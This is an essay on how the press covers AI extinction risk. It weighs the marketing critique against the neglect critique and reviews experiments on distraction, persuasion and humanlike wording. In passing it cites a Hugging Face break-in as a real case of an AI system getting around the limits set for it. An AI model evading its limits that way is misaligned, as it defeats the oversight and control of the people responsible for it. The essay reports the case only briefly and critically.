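In *Selling You The End Of The World*, from June 2026, the American technology journalist Karl Bode argues that a company that warns of losing control of its product is also telling investors how powerful the product is, just as several AI companies prepare to sell shares. He adds that frightened lawmakers may then accept rules that the big companies wrote themselves and that hurt smaller rivals. He also argues that when software does damage, a story about a rogue machine shifts the blame from the people who built it badly, a point he returned to a month later in *AI Doomsday Bullshit Is Getting Tired*.

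Bode's example was a wave of reports that Anthropic had called for a pause in AI development. Anthropic had written that slowing down would "likely be a good thing" if it could be done effectively, but that it could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. Bode was right that this was much less than a call for a pause. He suggests replacing "AI" with "software automation" in a headline to see whether it still sounds impressive.

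The charge itself is older. Weiss-Blatt had already described Sam Altman's warnings as "AI panic marketing" in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook*.

Some of the evidence doesn't fit the charge very well. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* observes that the founders of AI companies have repeatedly told people that AI could replace them or worse, and now seem baffled that people believe it. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, notes that AI shares fell during September's warnings. According to *AI's risks are no reason for panic*, a Bloomberg editorial in The Korea Times, OpenAI then withheld its latest model over safety concerns, which costs a company sales. The editorial also mentions a regulatory filing in which Anthropic conceded that its products may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".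 That is weaker evidence of sincerity than it seems, since lawyers tend to list every conceivable risk in such filings.

A company can believe its own warning and still profit from it. Its interest gives a reporter a reason to check the claim, but doesn't show that the claim is false. A firm that sells smoke alarms has an interest in saying that house fires kill people, and fire services' records show that they do. If the firm would say so whether or not it was true, its statement isn't evidence either way, and customers need the records.

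People who play down the danger have interests too. Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, described public discussion of AI as "shot through with hysterical fear and paranoia". A reporter who discounts Anthropic's warnings because Anthropic sells AI should discount this description as well. A claim deserves more weight when it goes against the speaker's interests, or when outsiders repeat the test behind it, as the AI Security Institute partly did with Claude Mythos Preview.

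Bode's account of the September coverage is wrong in a different way. In *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (2026), he wrote that the press had told the public that software had gained human-level awareness and was about to kill everybody. He attributed much the same belief to Jacob Coxon, but Coxon feared future systems, not current ones. Bode's stronger objection was that Coxon had offered no evidence for his prediction.

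### The case that the press has looked away

Shakeel Hashim, who edits the AI newsletter Transformer and was then grants director at Tarbell, wrote in December 2024 that if you mention artificial general intelligence (AGI) to most journalists, "you'll get an eyeroll and a scoff". In *The media reckons with AGI*, he compared this reaction to coverage of climate change. NASA scientist James Hansen told the US Senate in 1988 that the danger was real and imminent, but reporters gave doubters equal time for decades. Hashim said AI researchers might be wrong about AGI, but argued that people at AI companies sincerely expect to build it. He warned that if reporters treat the subject as a publicity stunt, the companies will make decisions for everyone without public debate. He also discussed this gap between journalists and researchers with Filan (2025) in *Shakeel Hashim on AI Journalism*.

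The climate comparison supports his case less than he suggests, because AI researchers agree far less about extinction or the date of AGI than climate scientists do about climate change.

Some outlets dismissed the danger outright. The Daily Beast's *AI Doomers Are Starting to Admit It* stated, without attributing the opinion to anyone, that the risks of superintelligent AI are "purely theoretical and fictional" and just a science-fiction trope. "Theoretical" is defensible because nobody has built a superintelligence, but a danger's appearance in fiction isn't evidence against it.

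In *An Inconvenient Truth About AI* (2026), the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman similarly complains that journalists "deserve much of the blame" for how little people know about AI's progress. For example, he says that not one major news site put Mythos on its front page the day Anthropic announced it. Several outlets did report it that day, so his complaint is about prominence. He also overstates the danger when he says the model could hack anything from power grids to water systems, because it had failed the AI Security Institute's first simulation involving industrial equipment.

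In response to the marketing argument, Bregman grants that frightening stories can raise a company's value, but says that independent academics with no shares in the industry have also brought their forecasts forward. This is a better reply than vouching for the executives' honesty, although the academics and executives may be relying on the same test results.

At least one reporter's headlines changed noticeably over a year. In August 2025, *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (Wong, 2025) in The Atlantic described the industry's pessimists as "more panicked—and harder to dismiss". In August 2026, Holmes (2026), in *P(doom) rising*, shared another of Wong's articles, "It May Be Time to Panic About AI", with a mailing list.

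Bloomberg's editorial reached the opposite conclusion in October 2026. It said the evidence called for "prudence more than panic", because experts don't agree that extinction is likely and because 2026's incidents came from poor oversight and engineering. Both reasons are sound but less reassuring than they seem. Experts may not agree that extinction is unlikely either. Safety researchers also worry about poor oversight, since a mistake like the one that led to a break-in at Hugging Face could do more harm with a more capable model.

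### Size, motives and attention

Cal Newport, the computer scientist who questioned how new Mythos Preview's abilities were, disputes the size of the danger. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, he says that OpenAI and Anthropic can't create a superintelligence because nobody knows how. If he is right, their employees' warnings are mistaken, even if they are sincere.

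Natasha Lennard argues in The Intercept that, whatever the executives believe, talk of extinction is a "highly convenient" way to avoid dealing with the harm that AI already does. She found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres was growing and AI was facing bans in classrooms. Her argument is about the effect of the warnings, so a reporter can't answer it by showing that Dario Amodei believes them.

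Science and Culture Today's *Who Benefits from Apocalyptic Claims About AI?* (2026) quotes Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, telling Anderson Cooper that AI won't kill everyone by 2030, and that constant attention to "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies has made the situation worse". Charlie Warzel of The Atlantic told Straight Arrow News that a healthy press should concentrate on what is possible now.

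*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) says that to prove extinction talk is a distraction, someone would need to show that it causes something, such as more hype and investment, which in turn draws effort away from present harms. Each step is open to doubt. For instance, ChatGPT may have caused both the growth in investment and the worry about extinction. But the paper accepts that extinction talk could cause some distraction if people discuss only abstract future systems and explicitly play down current harms.

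Journalists may have other reasons for neglecting present harms. Techdirt's *If You’re Going To Defend AI And Whine About Its Critics* criticises an article that reduced opposition to data centres to complaints about noise, disruption and a lack of jobs. Techdirt blames journalists' wish to keep their access to powerful companies. If that is the cause, newspapers would neglect these harms even if nobody mentioned extinction. And the content analyses found far more stories about jobs, privacy and discrimination than about extinction, at least up to 2024.

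### Old claims, checked in October 2026

In June 2023, British newspapers reported a warning from Matt Clifford, an adviser to the prime minister, that AI could be powerful enough to kill many people within two years. No known mass killing with AI followed, so anyone who read the headlines as predicting one by mid-2025 was misled. But Clifford was talking about what AI might be capable of. If Anthropic was right in June 2026 that Mythos 5 without safeguards could help well-resourced attackers, part of what he feared did arrive, perhaps a year later than he warned.

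Three months before Clifford's warning, The New York Times published an opinion article in which the linguist Noam Chomsky and two colleagues dismissed ChatGPT. Bregman quotes them describing such a system as a "lumbering statistical engine for pattern matching", incapable of real thought. AI systems have since won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and solved mathematical problems that had stumped researchers for decades. Readers who concluded in 2023 that such systems would stay bad at hard problems were wrong, though the claim about real thought may still be right.

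Hashim's advice to take the subject seriously has held up better than the forecast he reported, which was that many people working at AI companies expected AGI within two years, meaning by the end of 2026. Whether that forecast was right depends on which of his two descriptions of AGI a reader uses. AI arguably now matches people "across a wide range of cognitive tasks". But it can't do everything that humans can do, and even Bregman wrote in 2026 that every step forward in AI still requires people.

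We learn much less by waiting when the forecast is of an unlikely disaster. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 Washington Post article that called extinction by AI "a purely hypothetical risk". Kurtz (2025), a Fox News commentator, quoted a New York Times headline from October 2025, "The A.I. Prompt That Could End the World". The fact that no such disaster has happened doesn't show that the Post was right or the Times wrong, because extinction is hypothetical until it happens, and the Times wrote only that a prompt could end the world.

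A calculation shows how little a quiet decade would settle. Suppose one expert gives a 10% chance of extinction within ten years, another gives 1%, and a reader finds them equally believable. Ten years pass and everyone is still alive. The first expert had given that outcome a 90% chance and the second 99%, so the reader's confidence in the first expert should now be

0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.99) ≈ 0.48

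or 48%, down from 50%. If the first expert had said 95% instead of 10%, the reader's confidence would fall to about 5%. Hindsight can therefore discredit people who are nearly certain of a disaster by a given date, but it can barely separate a worried expert from a relaxed one. Science and Culture Today makes this mistake when it points out that the Doomsday Clock, a symbolic measure of the danger of global catastrophe, has never reached midnight since 1947. People could have been in serious danger for much of that time and survived.

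A reporter can still check the nearer steps in an argument. Safety researchers had long warned that AI systems might get around the limits set for them, and the Hugging Face break-in was a real case. A 2023 article that treats this step as science fiction now looks wrong, though the break-in doesn't prove the rest of the argument.

### Do extinction stories distract readers?

The best evidence on this comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. In two of the experiments all the participants were American, and in the other half were British.

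Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to read five headlines with a short opening text about AI as a threat to humanity, about its immediate harms or about its benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that they would be consistent. Participants then rated what AI is capable of causing, how likely various outcomes are and how great their impact would be, though not every study asked all three questions.

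These are the main effects of the extinction headlines:

| What people rated | Scale | Earlier study | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 (study 1) | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 (study 1) | +0.12* |
| Impact of immediate harms | 1–10 | −0.42* (study 2) | +0.11* |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1–10 | +0.36* (study 2) | +0.07* |

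An asterisk marks a result that was not statistically significant after correcting for testing many outcomes at once. The headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Concern about immediate harms did not generally fall, and every group rated those harms as more likely than existential ones.

The only sign of distraction is the 0.42-point fall in the second study, which narrowly missed significance (corrected P = 0.051, against the usual threshold of 0.05). The third study was larger and found a small difference in the opposite direction. Hoes and Gilardi concluded that they had no "consistent evidence" of distraction, a more cautious claim than their title. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary that takes extinction risk seriously, went further and said the distraction claim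 "simply is not true".

The experiments measured what individuals worry about after reading a few headlines. Lennard and other critics are also concerned about which laws politicians pass and which problems get funding or newspaper coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, makes the same distinction and treats the wider question as open. A reader can worry about both extinction and biased software, but a parliamentary committee with limited time has to choose which to discuss. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

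Extinction stories may also be a poor way to get people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction haven't produced sustained public involvement. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, misjudge exponential growth and can't easily picture themselves in the story. They found that messages about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, raised more concern. Several of them work for organisations that try to influence opinion or policy, which gives them practical experience but also a stake in the findings.

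### An evening at Harvard

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard University event in March 2026 for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions at the end.

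About 180 people came, and 89 completed the survey both before and after. Respondents chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60%, for the chance that AI will cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, assuming that companies proceed largely unimpeded.

The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. A reporter who wrote that the audience's estimate had "jumped from 50% to 70%" would make the change sound bigger than it was. The average, calculated from the range midpoints, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 didn't change their answer, 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

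The 15 newcomers, who had heard only a little about the subject, changed their answers most. Nine gave higher answers and none gave lower ones, with an average rise of 12 percentage points. Of the ten self-described experts, none gave higher answers and two gave lower ones, too few to show a trend. Newcomers also became more confident in their answers, although they had heard the case mainly from one of its best-known advocates.

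The audience had chosen to attend an evening talk about a book with an alarming title. Even before the talk, their median estimate was about 50%, compared with 5% when AI Impacts asked AI researchers a similar question. Only the audience was asked to assume that companies were unimpeded, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but this audience was clearly unusual. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this, and that people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker.

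The survey had no comparison group that heard a different talk, so it can't show how much of the change came from Soares's argument. The result suggests that a detailed argument can change the views of people new to the subject. But an hour with an author is very different from a news story, so we can't use the result to predict how newspaper readers will respond.

### Humanlike wording and trust

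Critics often say that describing AI in humanlike language makes people trust it too much. Nanna Inie, Emily Bender and two colleagues tested this in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024). They gave 954 people descriptions of made-up AI products, some in humanlike language and some in plain language. Overall, people were no more likely to trust the products described in humanlike language, though the result varied with the product and the kind of wording.

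In *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), Michelle Cohn and colleagues had 2,165 Americans use a simulated chatbot that called itself either "I" or "the system" and answered in text alone or in text with a voice. People rated the information as more accurate when the chatbot's answers included a voice. The word "I" made a difference in only one of the situations tested.

Neither experiment used news stories about dangerous behaviour, and a headline saying that an AI "lied" might well make readers trust it less instead. The experiments also didn't test Bender's other main objection, that humanlike language makes readers forget who is responsible. Researchers could test that by giving people two versions of the Hugging Face story and asking whom they blame.

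### What happens after the tenth warning?

Newspaper readers have seen warnings about AI for years, but Hoes and Gilardi let each person take part in only one of their studies, and Kestin and Soares surveyed their audience on a single evening.

Repeated warnings might increase readers' concern, because people tend to find a statement more believable when they have seen it before. Or readers might stop paying attention, especially if each warning seems to come to nothing. Forlini suggested a third possibility in Fortune, that such warnings leave the public "unsettled, anxious, and unsure what to do next". That is plausible, but she gave it as an observation and didn't cite a study.

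People will still look at a warning about AI after a quiet period. In March 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) said that people had moved on from the warnings of 2023 and were using AI to plan their children's birthday parties. Six months later, Coxon's first post had well over 100 million views, though view counts don't measure whether people believe a warning or act on it.

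Researchers could learn more by sending randomly chosen groups different news stories over several months. One group would get frequent warnings, another occasional warnings, and a third warnings with practical advice. They would need to measure trust in the press as well as fear, because readers who no longer believe a newspaper won't heed its warnings.
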